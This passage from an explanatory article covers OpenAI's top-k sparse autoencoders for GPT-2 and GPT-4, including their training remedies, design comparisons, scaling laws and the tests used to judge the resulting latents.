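The other remedy is an auxiliary loss, which the paper calls AuxK and which resembles an earlier Anthropic technique known as "ghost grads". It gives the dead latents a task of their own, which is to model whatever the active latents failed to reconstruct. At each step the autoencoder computes the leftover error $e$. It then takes the set $D$ of dead latents with the highest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and uses only these to build an estimate $\hat{e}$ of the leftover:

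$$e = x - \hat{x} \qquad\qquad \hat{e} = \sum_{i \in D} p_i v_i$$

The squared error of the estimate goes into the full loss with a small weight, typically 1/32:

$$\text{full loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{32} \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2$$

In the six-latent example, with directions at right angles, the leftover is $0.4v_2 + 0.9v_4 - 1.0v_5 + 1.7v_6$, and its squared length is 4.86. Suppose latents 4 and 6 are dead and $D$ has room for only one. Latent 6 has the higher pre-activation, so the estimate is $1.7v_6$, and subtracting it reduces the leftover's squared length to 1.97. Latent 6 still adds nothing to the main reconstruction, but it now gets corrections that move it toward patterns missing from that reconstruction. Its pre-activation may eventually rise enough to put it in the top *k*.

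The auxiliary loss adds only about 10 percent to the computation needed for training, because it reuses the pre-activations from the encoder, which accounts for most of that computation. In the largest runs the loss very occasionally came out as an invalid number, so the researchers set it to zero in those cases to keep it from ruining the run. They did not find the results very sensitive to the number of dead latents in $D$ or to the weight.

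Gao and colleagues tested the remedies by training autoencoders with 2 million latents on GPT‑2 small, with *k* = 32. Without either remedy, up to 90 percent of the latents ended up dead. With one or both, the number of dead latents rose sharply at first and then generally fell for the rest of training. They credited most of the improvement to the combination. In the autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT‑4, which used both remedies, 7 percent were dead.

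The 90 and 7 percent come from different language models and dictionaries of different sizes, so they are not a before-and-after comparison. Still, 7 percent is impressively low for the larger dictionary. Almost 15 million latents were alive, more than the roughly 12 million in Anthropic's largest autoencoder, which had twice as many latents in total. But a latent counts as alive if it is active just once in 10 million tokens, whether or not anyone can tell what it represents.

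### Comparison with ReLU, Gated and ProLU autoencoders

By early 2024, several groups had noticed the shrinkage problem and proposed solutions. Gao and colleagues compared top-k with two of these solutions and with the standard ReLU autoencoder.

In the Gated autoencoder of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, one part of the encoder, the gate, selects which latents are active, and another part estimates how large they should be. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate, so it can turn latents off without shrinking those that stay on. The gate's yes-or-no output provides no gradient, so training needs an extra loss term that measures how well the gate's underlying values reconstruct the input on their own. This term increases the compute for each training step by up to 50 percent. Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that, in typical settings, a Gated autoencoder needed half as many active latents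 as a standard one to reconstruct the input about as well.

ProLU, which Glen Taggart proposed in 2024, learns a positive threshold for each latent during training. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and values below it become zero. The threshold has no usable gradient, so ProLU's two versions each use a different approximation. The underlying idea predates the use of sparse autoencoders on language models. *Zero-bias autoencoders and the benefits of co-adapting features* (2014) argued for separating the choice of active units from the values they take.

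With 32,768 latents, top-k autoencoders reconstructed the activations better than ReLU and ProLU autoencoders with the same number of active latents, and about as well as gated autoencoders. With the number of active latents fixed at 128, the error fell faster for top-k than for ReLU as the total number of latents grew. This mattered because the project was aiming for millions of latents, and an advantage at small sizes could have disappeared at that scale.

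Top-k had a clearer lead on downstream loss, which measures how much worse the language model predicts text when it runs on the reconstruction. On GPT‑2 small, with 131,072 latents, top-k beat all the other designs, including Gated. Its reconstruction errors also did less damage to the model's predictions than errors of the same size from the other designs. The results on GPT‑4 also favored top-k, but the researchers were less confident in those runs.

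There is also some evidence that the latents of top-k autoencoders are easier to describe. The researchers had a program describe each latent as a set of short token patterns. For top-k autoencoders, these descriptions covered more than 1.5 times as much of the latents' activity as they did for ReLU autoencoders of the same size and similar sparsity, and they were only slightly less precise. This is probably because the top-k rule sets most weak activations to zero, and those are the least likely to fit a latent's description.

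OpenAI's researchers trained the competing designs themselves, which may have favored the top-k autoencoder, since people tend to get the best results from the method they know best. But they tried several learning rates and penalty weights for each alternative, and on GPT‑2 small they trained the ReLU autoencoders for eight passes over 6.4 billion tokens and the others for six. They also countered dead latents in the alternatives, for instance by resetting them four times during training, and ended up with no more of them than in the top-k autoencoders. One version of ProLU remains hard to judge, because on GPT‑2 small it always had fewer than 25 active latents, even with a very weak penalty.

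The comparison is strong evidence that top-k is better than the standard ReLU autoencoder, and weaker evidence that it is better than Gated. Even where top-k and Gated performed equally well, top-k was more practical for a very large training run. Its extra loss term increased compute by about 10 percent, compared with up to 50 percent for Gated's, and the researchers could set the number of active latents directly instead of finding a penalty weight by trial and error.

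### The cost of a fixed k

A top-k autoencoder uses exactly *k* latents for every token, regardless of how much there is to represent. In the six-latent example, the rule discards a pre-activation of 1.7 because two others are larger. If the next token had pre-activations of 3.1, 0.2, 0.1, −0.4, −0.8 and −1.1, the rule would keep the 0.2, which may only be interference from the first latent. Gao and colleagues listed this as a limitation and wrote that it would be better to fix the average number of active latents and let the number vary by token.

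Some of their results suggest that tokens do differ in this way. Tokens late in a passage were harder to reconstruct than early ones, possibly because the model has more information to represent by then. In GPT‑2 small, the most frequently active latent was active on about 40 percent of tokens, and more often toward the end of a passage. It seemed that this latent should have been active even more often, and the researchers suspected that the top-k rule was cutting off its lower values. Later designs, including the autoencoders in *Gemma Scope* (2024), let the number of active latents vary from token to token.

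Top-k autoencoders also overfit to the value of *k* used in training. Ideally, the latents would form a progressive code, in which the largest few give a rough reconstruction and each further one improves it. The researchers tested this by changing *k* in trained autoencoders. The reconstruction kept improving up to the original *k* and slightly beyond it, then got substantially worse, although the damage to the language model's predictions was milder. Training had used only the top *k* values for each token, so it had not made the lower-ranked ones accurate. Makhzani and Frey had also found that using more latents after training helped, in their case for classifying images, where two or three times the original *k* worked best.

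The solution, Multi-TopK, is to train with more than one value of *k* at once. Writing $L(k)$ for the squared error with *k* active latents, the researchers found that two terms were enough:

$$\text{loss} = L(k) + \tfrac{1}{8} L(4k)$$

An autoencoder with *k* = 32, for example, is also trained to give a good reconstruction with 128 latents, though the error with 128 counts for only an eighth as much. Training this way produced a progressive code at every value the researchers tried, but the reconstruction at the original *k* was slightly worse than with plain top-k training.

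Multi-TopK also makes the fixed *k* less of a constraint after training. A user can replace the top-k rule with a single threshold for all tokens, so that some tokens get more latents than others. In an autoencoder trained with plain top-k, the threshold gives worse reconstructions than the top-k rule if the average number of active latents is above the original *k*. With Multi-TopK, the two methods did almost equally well. Gao and colleagues left these experiments out of the version of the paper published at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, but still listed the fixed *k* first among the limitations.

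## How was it scaled to 16 million latents, and what did the scaling laws show?

Gao and colleagues trained the 16-million-latent autoencoder on GPT‑4's activations for 40 billion tokens. A run of that size takes too much compute to repeat until the settings are right, so they first trained many smaller autoencoders, found the learning rate (the size of the adjustments during training) that worked best for each, and extrapolated the trend. They also used the smaller runs to derive scaling laws, which are formulas for how the reconstruction error falls as an autoencoder gets more latents or more compute.

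### The run on GPT‑4

The researchers recorded GPT‑4's residual stream five-sixths of the way through the network because they wanted a layer that contained many features but was not yet used mainly to predict the next token. In early tests on GPT‑2 small, autoencoders trained on the last layer were worse than those trained three-quarters of the way through. Anthropic had used the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, so the two companies' dictionaries describe different stages of a model's processing.

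The error also depends on the layer. In GPT‑2 small, it was lowest at the early layers and rose in later ones, then dropped at the final layer. An error figure for GPT‑4 therefore applies only to the layer where it was measured.

The 40 billion tokens amount to about 625 million passages of 64 tokens, or roughly 50 English words, each. Gao and colleagues listed the short passages as a limitation because GPT‑4's most interesting behavior may need more text. The measured error is probably also lower than it would be on long documents, since later tokens are harder to reconstruct.

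The researchers did not state *k* in their description of this run. The scaling laws depend heavily on *k*, so the run is hard to compare with them.

In most of OpenAI's experiments, the autoencoder processed 131,072 tokens, or 2,048 passages, before each weight update. Earlier projects had typically used batches of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. If the largest run also used the bigger batches, it took about 305,000 training steps; with batches of 4,096 tokens, it would have taken nearly 10 million. Large batches let many processors work at once and spend less of their time exchanging data. In tests on GPT‑2 small, larger batches did not noticeably worsen the final error as long as the other settings suited them, but batch size did affect how low an error the autoencoder could reach with limited compute.

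Training at this scale also caused numerical problems. Averaging over so many tokens makes the gradients, which determine how each weight changes, tiny. The researchers used Adam, a standard training algorithm that divides each gradient by an estimate of its usual size plus a small constant. If the constant isn't much smaller than the gradients, it distorts the weight changes. The researchers set this constant to 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ in many experiments and lower still in some of the largest runs. On GPT‑4 they also had to cap the size of the gradients, because training otherwise became unstable at high learning rates.

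### Why a wide, shallow network is awkward to split up

The autoencoder has only two layers, but both are enormous. If GPT‑4's residual stream were only as wide as GPT‑2 small's (768 numbers), an encoder and decoder with 16.8 million latents (2²⁴) would together contain about 26 billion weights. OpenAI has not published GPT‑4's width, but it is presumably much larger. Training also stores three more numbers for each weight, two for the Adam optimizer and one for a running average of the weights. No single GPU has enough memory to hold all of this.

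Companies often split large language models by layer, a method called pipeline parallelism. Each GPU holds a few consecutive layers and passes its results to the next GPU, so many GPUs can work on different pieces of data at the same time. A network with two layers can hardly be split this way.

Another common method, fully sharded data parallelism, stores a slice of every layer on each GPU. A GPU collects the rest of a layer shortly before using it, ideally while computing the previous one. This works well for networks with many moderately sized layers. But each of the autoencoder's layers is half the network, so a GPU would have little else to compute while collecting one. Gao and colleagues considered both methods inapplicable.

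OpenAI split the autoencoders' layers into parts called shards. The largest autoencoder had 512 shards, each with about 32,768 latents. OpenAI combined this with data parallelism, in which copies of a network process different tokens and then pool their gradients.

The top-k rule complicates this kind of split. In a ReLU autoencoder, whether a latent is active depends only on its own pre-activation, so each shard can compute its active latents independently. Under the top-k rule, only the *k* latents with the largest pre-activations among all 16 million are active, so the shards have to exchange their largest pre-activations to identify the active latents.

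To reduce this traffic, the researchers limited how many candidates each shard could send. They used a capacity factor of 2, which usually means twice the number a shard would send if the winners were spread evenly. A shard with more winners than that would lose some of them. The researchers thought they could make the exchange even more efficient, but only by modifying NCCL, Nvidia's library for communication between GPUs.

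They saved much more by exploiting sparsity. The encoder has to compute all 16 million pre-activations for every token, because the largest can't be identified in advance. The decoder then needs only the *k* selected latents. If *k* is 32, it adds up 32 vectors, whereas an ordinary matrix multiplication would process all 16 million and multiply nearly all of them by zero. The researchers wrote kernels, low-level programs for the GPU, that skip the zeros when computing both the reconstruction and the gradients.

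In theory, the kernels make training up to six times as efficient. A training step normally involves six large multiplications, two to compute the reconstruction and four to compute gradients. With the kernels, only the encoder's initial multiplication still has to run in full. In practice, that multiplication accounted for much of the compute, and the pre-activations, 2.2 trillion for a batch of 131,072 tokens, took up much of the memory. Gao and colleagues wrote that a naive implementation can be ten times slower than theirs at the largest sizes.

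Even with these kernels, the compute needed to process a token grows roughly in proportion to the number of latents. The researchers suggested combining autoencoders with a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token to only a small part of a network, so that compute per token would no longer depend on the number of latents. They left this to future work.

### Error on a budget and error at convergence

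Gao and colleagues divided the reconstruction error by the error of always predicting the average activation, so 0 is a perfect reconstruction and 1 is no better than predicting the average. They then examined the effect of size on this error in two ways, to answer different questions.

Companies that train language models usually want the lowest loss they can get for a fixed amount of compute. That often means stopping before a model has learned everything it can, because the remaining compute would do more good in a larger model. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had applied this approach to autoencoders in April 2024, with a loss that combined reconstruction and sparsity. OpenAI's researchers could hold sparsity fixed and look at reconstruction alone. If $C$ is the compute for an autoencoder as a fraction of what it took to pretrain GPT‑4, the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted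 is

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

The curve gives an error of 0.41 for a billionth of GPT‑4's pretraining compute, 0.31 for a ten-millionth and 0.24 for a hundred-thousandth. Each hundredfold increase in compute removes about a third of the part of the error above 0.09. The researchers plotted only compute budgets below a thousandth of GPT‑4's, and the smallest autoencoders did not follow the curve.

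They also called this approach "arguably unprincipled" for autoencoders. People use a language model for its predictions, but nobody needs an autoencoder's reconstructions, because the original activations are already available. The latents are the useful product, and lower error doesn't always make them better. Picking one latent out of 131,072 takes 17 bits, and picking one out of 16.8 million takes 24. With the same *k*, the larger autoencoder can therefore convey more about the activations just by having more latents. An infinitely large dictionary could have a separate latent for every possible activation vector. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with *k* = 1 and reveal nothing about how the activations are organized.

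The other approach is to fix the number of latents and train until the error has practically stopped falling. This shows the best reconstruction the training method can achieve with a dictionary of that size, regardless of how much compute it takes. It needs a learning rate about four times lower than the best one for a fixed compute budget. The highest learning rate at which training converges also falls as the dictionary grows, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ latents, so it is about 11 times lower with 128 times as many latents. Gao and colleagues thought the ideal amount of training in practice was somewhere between the two approaches.

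### A formula for latents and sparsity together

For converged autoencoders on GPT‑4, Gao and colleagues fitted one formula to both the total number of latents $n$ and the number of active latents $k$:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 \,+\, 0.26\ln k \,-\, 0.017\ln n \,-\, 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 \,-\, 0.085\ln k}$$

Increasing the number of latents, $n$, shrinks the left-hand term but not the right-hand term, which depends only on *k*.

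With *k* = 32, ln *k* is 3.466. The exponent of the left-hand term becomes 0.401 − 0.163 ln *n*, and that of the right-hand term becomes −1.615. The formula then simplifies to

$$L(n,32) \approx 1.49\,n^{-0.163} + 0.20$$

For 131,072 (2¹⁷) latents, the left-hand term is 0.22 and the predicted error is 0.42. The table repeats the calculation for larger dictionaries and for *k* = 128.

| Latents | Active latents (*k*) | Part that shrinks with more latents | Part that stays | Predicted error |
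|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 (2¹⁷) | 32 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| About 1 million (2²⁰) | 32 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| About 16.8 million (2²⁴) | 32 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 131,072 (2¹⁷) | 128 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| About 1 million (2²⁰) | 128 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| About 16.8 million (2²⁴) | 128 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

The values for 16.8 million latents are extrapolations. The researchers' plot of this fit stops short of a million latents, so even the values for 2²⁰ latents are slightly outside the plotted range. These values are also predictions for a fully trained autoencoder, but the 16-million-latent one was not fully trained.

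At *k* = 32, adding latents reduces the error modestly. Doubling the number of latents cuts the part of the error that depends on it by 11 percent, and halving that part takes about 71 times as many latents. With 128 times as many, the total error falls from 0.42 to 0.30.

Raising *k* helps much more than adding latents. With 131,072 latents, going from 32 active latents to 128 lowers the predicted error from 0.42 to 0.34. Reaching 0.34 at *k* = 32 would take about 2.4 million latents, nearly 19 times as many. The error also falls faster with dictionary size when *k* is larger, because the coefficient on ln *k* ln *n* is negative. The exponent on *n* is −0.163 at *k* = 32 and −0.22 at *k* = 128.

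But a reader trying to work out what the model represents at a token then has 128 latents to interpret instead of 32. The formula also applies only while *k* is small compared with the width of the residual stream. When the two are close, reconstruction becomes trivial, because as many directions as there are dimensions can combine to form any vector. In GPT‑2 small, which has 768 dimensions, the trends bent clearly at *k* = 512. Many latents were active on a large share of tokens, and enlarging the dictionary lowered the error much less than it did at smaller *k*.

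### The error that more latents do not remove

The part of the error that remains is called the irreducible loss. Scaling laws for language models often include such a term, because even a perfect model can't always predict the next token. An autoencoder, however, receives as input the same activation vector it has to reproduce, and a large enough one could reproduce it exactly, so the researchers expected the error to approach zero. Alec Radford, a co-author of the paper, suggested including the term anyway, and it substantially improved the fit for both kinds of scaling law.

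Gao and colleagues said they did not fully understand why. They hypothesized that activations are a mixture of components with different amounts of structure, some of which are much harder for a sparse autoencoder to learn than others. The least structured components may be pure noise, with no repeated patterns for latents to represent.

To test how error scales on noise, OpenAI's researchers trained autoencoders with *k* = 32 on random vectors of the same length as GPT‑2 small's activations. The error on these vectors fell as $n^{-0.04}$, compared with about $n^{-0.26}$ on the real activations. Halving the error would take about 14 times as many latents for the real activations and about 34 million times as many for noise, so the error on noise looks almost constant over any range of sizes that researchers can test.

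The experiment shows that noise could produce a seemingly irreducible term, but not that GPT‑4's activations contain that much noise. The researchers also mentioned another possibility, that the activations have kinds of structure other than sparse sums of directions. An autoencoder can ignore noise without missing anything important, but if the leftover error is structure it can't express, it will miss part of what the model represents no matter how many latents it has.

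The size of the constant term is also not well established. The fixed-budget curve levels off at 0.09, whereas the joint formula gives 0.20 at *k* = 32 and about 0.16 at *k* = 512. If the error had a firm lower limit, the two fits should agree more closely. The constant probably reflects components whose error falls very slowly, and its value depends on which runs the researchers included.

### Larger language models need larger dictionaries

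Gao and colleagues also varied the language model whose activations the autoencoders were trained on. Keeping *k* at 32, they used a series of models with GPT‑4's architecture and training setup, from one with about a millionth of GPT‑4's pretraining compute up to GPT‑4 itself. Autoencoders trained on larger language models needed more latents to reach the same error.

The exponent was also worse for larger models, meaning that the error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. The gap in dictionary size between larger and smaller models therefore widens as the target error gets lower. This is the most discouraging of the scaling results for a safety team that wants to inspect each new generation of models, because a dictionary that is large enough for one model will be too small for its successor, and enlarging it will help less.

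Part of the effect may come from keeping *k* fixed. If a larger model represents more concepts on each token, 32 active latents will leave out more of them, however large the dictionary is. The joint formula suggests that raising *k* for larger models would recover some of the loss, but there would then be more latents to read per token. The researchers did not report how *k* would have to grow with the model.

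### The cost of training to convergence

A larger dictionary needs more training tokens, but the number of tokens grows more slowly than the number of latents. It rose roughly as $n^{0.6}$ on GPT‑2 small and $n^{0.65}$ on GPT‑4. Going from 131,072 latents to 16.8 million is a factor of 128, so on GPT‑4 the number of tokens increases by

$$128^{0.65} \approx 23$$

Each token also costs more to process, because the encoder has to compute a pre-activation for every latent. If that cost grows in proportion to the number of latents, the total compute increases by

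$$128 \times 128^{0.65} = 128^{1.65} \approx 3{,}000$$

The formula for *k* = 32 predicts that this 3,000-fold increase would lower the error from 0.42 to 0.30. The 3,000 figure is approximate. The researchers warned that their individual fits were noisy, especially for GPT‑4. They tried only a coarse set of learning rates, and the number of tokens needed to converge depends on the learning rate. With the exponent from GPT‑2 small, the increase would be about 2,400-fold.

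The trend can't continue indefinitely. When the dictionary grows 128-fold and the number of tokens only 23-fold, the average latent is active on less than a fifth as many training tokens. If this went on, training per latent would approach zero. Gao and colleagues concluded that the power law must break at some size, but they did not know where. Beyond that point, the number of tokens would have to grow almost as fast as the dictionary, and training compute would rise more steeply than $n^{1.65}$.

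The 16-million-latent autoencoder did not converge. The researchers wrote that they did not have time to finish training it because of compute constraints, and did not mention the company's 20 percent pledge. They left this autoencoder out of the converged series but plotted its best checkpoint (a version saved during training) alongside the trend.

A rough calculation suggests that the GPT‑4 autoencoder was trained on too few tokens to converge. In a test of different learning rates, Gao and colleagues found that autoencoders with 65,536 latents needed between 2.0 and 7.9 billion tokens to converge. The GPT‑4 autoencoder had 256 times as many latents. Applying the two exponents gives a requirement of between 56 and 290 billion tokens, so the 40 billion it received would be below even the lowest estimate. This calculation extends a noisy trend far beyond the sizes in that test, so it can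 only suggest that the shortfall was substantial.

This makes it harder to judge the method from its largest run, because some of the autoencoder's weaknesses may come from its design and others from too little training. Many of its GPT‑4 latents were not yet monosemantic, and Gao and colleagues thought a combination of better techniques, more latents and more training tokens might fix this. Testing whether more training would help this autoencoder would require resuming the run.

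OpenAI claimed in its announcement that the method showed "smooth and predictable scaling". The converged autoencoders support this claim, but only over the range of sizes in the fits. The 16-million-latent run was the best opportunity to check whether their trend continued far beyond that range, but it stopped early, so its error can't confirm or refute the prediction.

The same formulas can be extrapolated to the "billions or trillions of features" that OpenAI estimated. For 2³⁰ latents, about a billion, the joint formula predicts an error of 0.25 at *k* = 32, and training to convergence would take about 950 times as much compute as for a converged 16-million-latent autoencoder. For about a trillion latents, the predicted error is 0.22, and training would take almost 90 million times as much compute. These extrapolations are very uncertain, but they suggest that mapping GPT‑4's concepts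 by enlarging the dictionary alone would take an impractical amount of compute. OpenAI acknowledged that reaching such sizes would be challenging even with its improved techniques.

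## How good were the 16 million latents?

Gao and colleagues wanted latents that would help with steering a model, spotting anomalies or tracing how a model computes its answers. Low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee this, since an infinitely wide autoencoder with *k* = 1 would have perfect error and sparsity but be useless. They mostly left testing these applications to future work and used four easier tests as proxies. These measured how well the language model predicts text when it runs on the reconstruction, whether the dictionary contains features that people expect to find, whether a simple rule can describe when a latent is active, and whether removing a latent changes only a few predictions. For GPT‑4 they reported only the first two. They reported the other two for GPT‑2 small, so neither has published results for the 16 million latents.

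### Downstream loss

To measure downstream loss, the researchers run text through the language model up to the layer where they trained the autoencoder. They replace the residual stream with the autoencoder's reconstruction, run the remaining layers, and compare the predictions with the model's usual ones. The main measure is cross-entropy, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Text is never fully predictable, so even a perfect reconstruction would leave some cross-entropy. The researchers therefore subtract the model's normal loss.

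Reconstruction error can't replace this test, because it weighs every part of the activation vector equally, while the model may depend heavily on a small part. In GPT‑2 small, the activation at the first token of a passage is unusually easy to reconstruct, yet at most layers, replacing it with its reconstruction harms predictions more than doing the same at other tokens. The researchers attribute this to the very long vector at the first position, which they say mainly serves the attention heads at later tokens. The damage to predictions also kept growing toward the end of the network, even where the reconstruction error fell. But for autoencoders of different sizes at the same layer and the same *k*, error and damage followed a clean power law, so error is a reasonable guide for comparing them.

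None of this indicates whether a given loss is good or bad in absolute terms. Earlier papers compared it with the loss after zero ablation, which means setting the activations to zero, and reported how much of the gap the autoencoder closes:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{autoencoder}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{normal}}}$$

By this measure the 16-million-latent autoencoder recovers 98.2 percent of GPT‑4's performance. Gao and colleagues put the figure in a footnote, "for completeness", because they considered the baseline too easy to beat.

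GPT‑2 small shows how easily an autoencoder can recover most of the loss. The model's normal loss is about 3.3, and it is between 3.3 and 3.6 with the autoencoders that Bloom (2024) released in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. If zeroing the residual stream left the model guessing evenly among its 50,257 possible tokens, its loss would be 10.8. An autoencoder with a loss of 3.6 would then recover 96 percent of the difference between 10.8 and 3.3. One with a loss of 4.8 would still recover 80 percent, although the model would typically give the correct token less than a quarter of its usual probability.

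The baseline also varies with what researchers set to zero. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model and removed only the contribution of one layer's neurons, leaving the rest of the residual stream intact. Their autoencoder kept 79 percent of the benefit. Zeroing the whole residual stream five-sixths of the way through GPT‑4 destroys nearly everything the model has computed about the text. The difference between 79 and 98.2 percent therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's autoencoder was better.

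Gao and colleagues preferred to calculate how much pretraining compute an ordinary language model would need to match the loss of GPT‑4 running on the reconstruction. It would need 10 percent of GPT‑4's own pretraining compute. OpenAI's announcement described this result as performance equivalent to a model trained with roughly ten times less compute.

Both figures describe the same increase in loss. A language model learns the most common patterns of text with little compute, but each further reduction in loss takes far more compute than the one before. The missing 1.8 percent of the gap is as large as the improvement GPT‑4 got from the last nine-tenths of its pretraining compute. OpenAI didn't publish the underlying losses, but if zero ablation raised GPT‑4's loss by 10, the missing part would be 0.18, and the model would typically give the correct token about 84 percent of its usual probability.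 This difference is small per token, but companies spend enormous sums on improvements of this size.

The 10 percent figure measures compute, not the share of GPT‑4's concepts that the autoencoder captured. GPT‑4 with the autoencoder may also behave differently from a smaller model with the same average loss, since the two can fail on different text. The reconstruction is probably worst for rare concepts that have no latent of their own, and these barely affect an average over ordinary text. For someone searching for rare and dangerous behavior, the damage could be worse than the figure suggests. But the autoencoder was still improving when its training stopped, so the figure may understate what the method can do.

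### Probes for known features

If a dictionary is any good, it should contain features that people already know to look for, such as the language of a text or whether a review is positive. The researchers assembled 61 yes-or-no tasks of this kind. For each task and each latent, they fitted a probe, a simple formula that turns one number into a probability. With $z_i$ for the pre-activation of latent *i*, and *y* equal to 1 when the correct answer is yes and 0 when it is no, the probe's probability of a yes is

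$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w z_i + b)}}$$

and the score for the task is the lowest loss that any single latent achieves:

$$\min_{i,\,w,\,b}\; \text{average of}\; \bigl[-y \ln p_i - (1-y)\ln(1-p_i)\bigr]$$

The fitted numbers *w* and *b* differ for each latent and task. A probe that always outputs 50 percent has a loss of 0.693, and one that always assigns the correct answer a probability of 90 percent has a loss of 0.105. When the researchers used individual entries of GPT‑4's residual stream instead of latents, the average loss over the tasks was 0.600, only slightly better than always outputting 50 percent. This is expected under superposition, since a single entry mixes many concepts.

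The GPT‑4 autoencoders beat this baseline, and their scores improved throughout training, although they trained without the labels. The researchers compared autoencoders with about 131,000, 1 million and 16 million latents. In the largest, the features that the probes detect began to develop only after about 10 billion tokens, a quarter of the way through training.

Part of the latents' advantage over individual entries of the residual stream may come from their number, since some of the 16 million will match a given task by luck. But the number of latents stays the same during training, so luck can't explain why the scores kept improving. A stricter baseline would be a probe that uses all the entries together, because a concept can be easy to read from the whole vector even if no single entry reveals it.

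The score also uses pre-activations, which are the latents' values before the top-k rule removes most of them. A latent can therefore score well on a task even if it is often too weak to be among the *k* largest. A person looking only at the active latents would miss it in those cases.

On GPT‑2 small, autoencoders with more latents generally scored better. Increasing *k* raised scores at first and then lowered them. Top-k autoencoders usually beat ReLU ones with the same number of active latents, and both were substantially better than individual residual stream entries.

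The 61 tasks vary widely. Twenty-one concern two-word phrases such as "social security" and "prime factors", and nine involve identifying a European language. Eight use facts about people, including whether they are alive and whether they are athletes or politicians. Others test for news topics, toxic comments, ethical judgments, commonsense reasoning and text written by GPT‑2. It is reasonable to expect a single latent for French, but much less reasonable to expect one for the correct answer to a science question.

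Gao and colleagues acknowledged that the measure is quite noisy and relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. It also can't detect features that nobody thought to include, and finding those is one of the main reasons to train an autoencoder instead of a set of probes.

### Explanations with precision and recall

A person who reads a latent's activating examples can easily settle on an explanation that is too broad. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". If "stop" occurs 100 times in a text, ten of them in those two phrases, the explanation "active on the word *stop*" covers all ten activations, so its recall is 100 percent. But it also predicts activity on the other 90 occurrences, so its precision is only 10 percent. OpenAI's 2023 scoring method depended mostly on recall and rated this explanation highly.

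The problem gets worse as dictionaries grow, because their latents activate more rarely and on more specific inputs, while a broad explanation still covers every activating example. Checking an explanation's precision means examining many passages where it predicts activity, and using GPT‑4 to make those predictions, as in 2023, was too expensive.

The researchers used an improved version of Neuron to Graph, or N2G, a program that takes little compute and describes a latent as a set of short token patterns. It starts with up to 16 passages that activate the latent. Suppose one of them is "she moved to New York" and the latent is active on "York". The program removes tokens from the start of the passage as long as the latent keeps at least half of its original activation, and might end up with "New York". It then replaces each remaining token with a blank to test whether that token matters,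 and puts a wildcard in the pattern if it doesn't. The program also checks whether the latent depends on the position in the passage. The researchers measured recall on up to 16 further activating passages.

One latent in the paper is active in words such as "pranks" and "puns". N2G's patterns for it had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so they were nearly always right but missed almost half of the activations. Another latent is active among the digits of dates and serial numbers, and its patterns had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. A latent can be meaningful and still score low, because N2G can't express a concept that depends on the meaning of a passage. The latent for human flaws that OpenAI published would probably score low.

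On GPT‑2 small, the patterns fitted best when an autoencoder had many latents in total and few active ones. They also fitted well with only 2,048 latents and *k* = 512, but this result is misleading. The average latent is then active on a quarter of all tokens, and some are active almost constantly, so a pattern that matches nearly everything gets high precision and recall without explaining anything. These scores measure only whether a latent is active, not how strongly.

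The researchers also applied a language-model explanation score to 400 random latents from each of many GPT‑2 small autoencoders. They found it hard to see any trend in the results, except that the score could partly detect autoencoders whose latents were active too often.

A more demanding experiment tested explanations by their effect on downstream loss. The researchers predicted the value of every latent in a GPT‑2 small autoencoder from its N2G patterns alone, decoded these predictions into a reconstruction and ran the language model on it. Only the explained part of each latent then contributes to the model's predictions, so a poorly explained latent raises the loss, especially if it is active often. In the best case, the model did better than a bigram baseline, which predicts each token from the one before it. But as Gao and colleagues wrote in the conference version of the paper, most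 of the autoencoder's reconstruction remained unexplained.

This result is sobering because the autoencoder had already lost some of the model's performance before anyone tried to explain its latents. Richer explanations in plain English might recover much more. OpenAI had no affordable way to test that in 2024, and conceded in its announcement that it lacked good ways to check whether its interpretations were valid.

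### The effects of removing a latent

A latent may have a clear meaning and still play no distinct part in the model's computation, so Gao and colleagues examined how latents affect the model's output as well as what activates them. They hypothesized that if a model's computations are sparse, a natural feature should influence only a few of its predictions.

They tested this on GPT‑2 small by setting one active latent at a time to zero and recording how the model's scores changed for every token in its vocabulary, over a span of 16 positions. Shifting all the scores at a position by the same amount doesn't affect the probabilities, so they subtracted the median change at each position. If $d_j$ stands for the remaining changes, *V* for the size of the vocabulary and *T* for the number of positions, the measure is

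$$\frac{1}{VT} \cdot \frac{\bigl(\sum_j |d_j|\bigr)^2}{\sum_j d_j^2}$$

If *m* of the scores change by the same amount and the rest don't change, the second fraction equals *m*. The measure is therefore an effective share of the scores that the latent affects, with changes weighted by their size.

For the autoencoders' latents the share was 10 to 14 percent. For individual entries of the residual stream it was 60 percent, close to the 64 percent (2/π) expected from random changes. So the latents have much more focused effects than the raw entries do. But with GPT‑2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, 10 to 14 percent is still an effective 5,000 to 7,000 tokens at each position. Many of those changes could be too small to matter, but removing a latent clearly affects more than one token's prediction.

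Individual latents were often more impressive. One GPT‑2 latent activated inside quotation marks, especially nested ones, and raised the probability of tokens that close them. Another activated when an unexpected token broke a repeating pattern, and made further breaks more likely.

The researchers also searched for latents connected with a given behavior. They wrote a prompt, chose some next tokens that would show the behavior and others that would not, and calculated how strongly each latent pushed the model toward either group. In a GPT‑2 autoencoder with 131,072 latents and *k* = 32, they quickly found latents for profanity and for sexual content involving children. When they forced the profanity latent to negative values, the model swore much less, although it sometimes still copied swear words from the prompt. They published no comparable steering experiment on GPT‑4. OpenAI wrote in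 the announcement that it planned to test monitoring and steering in its frontier models.

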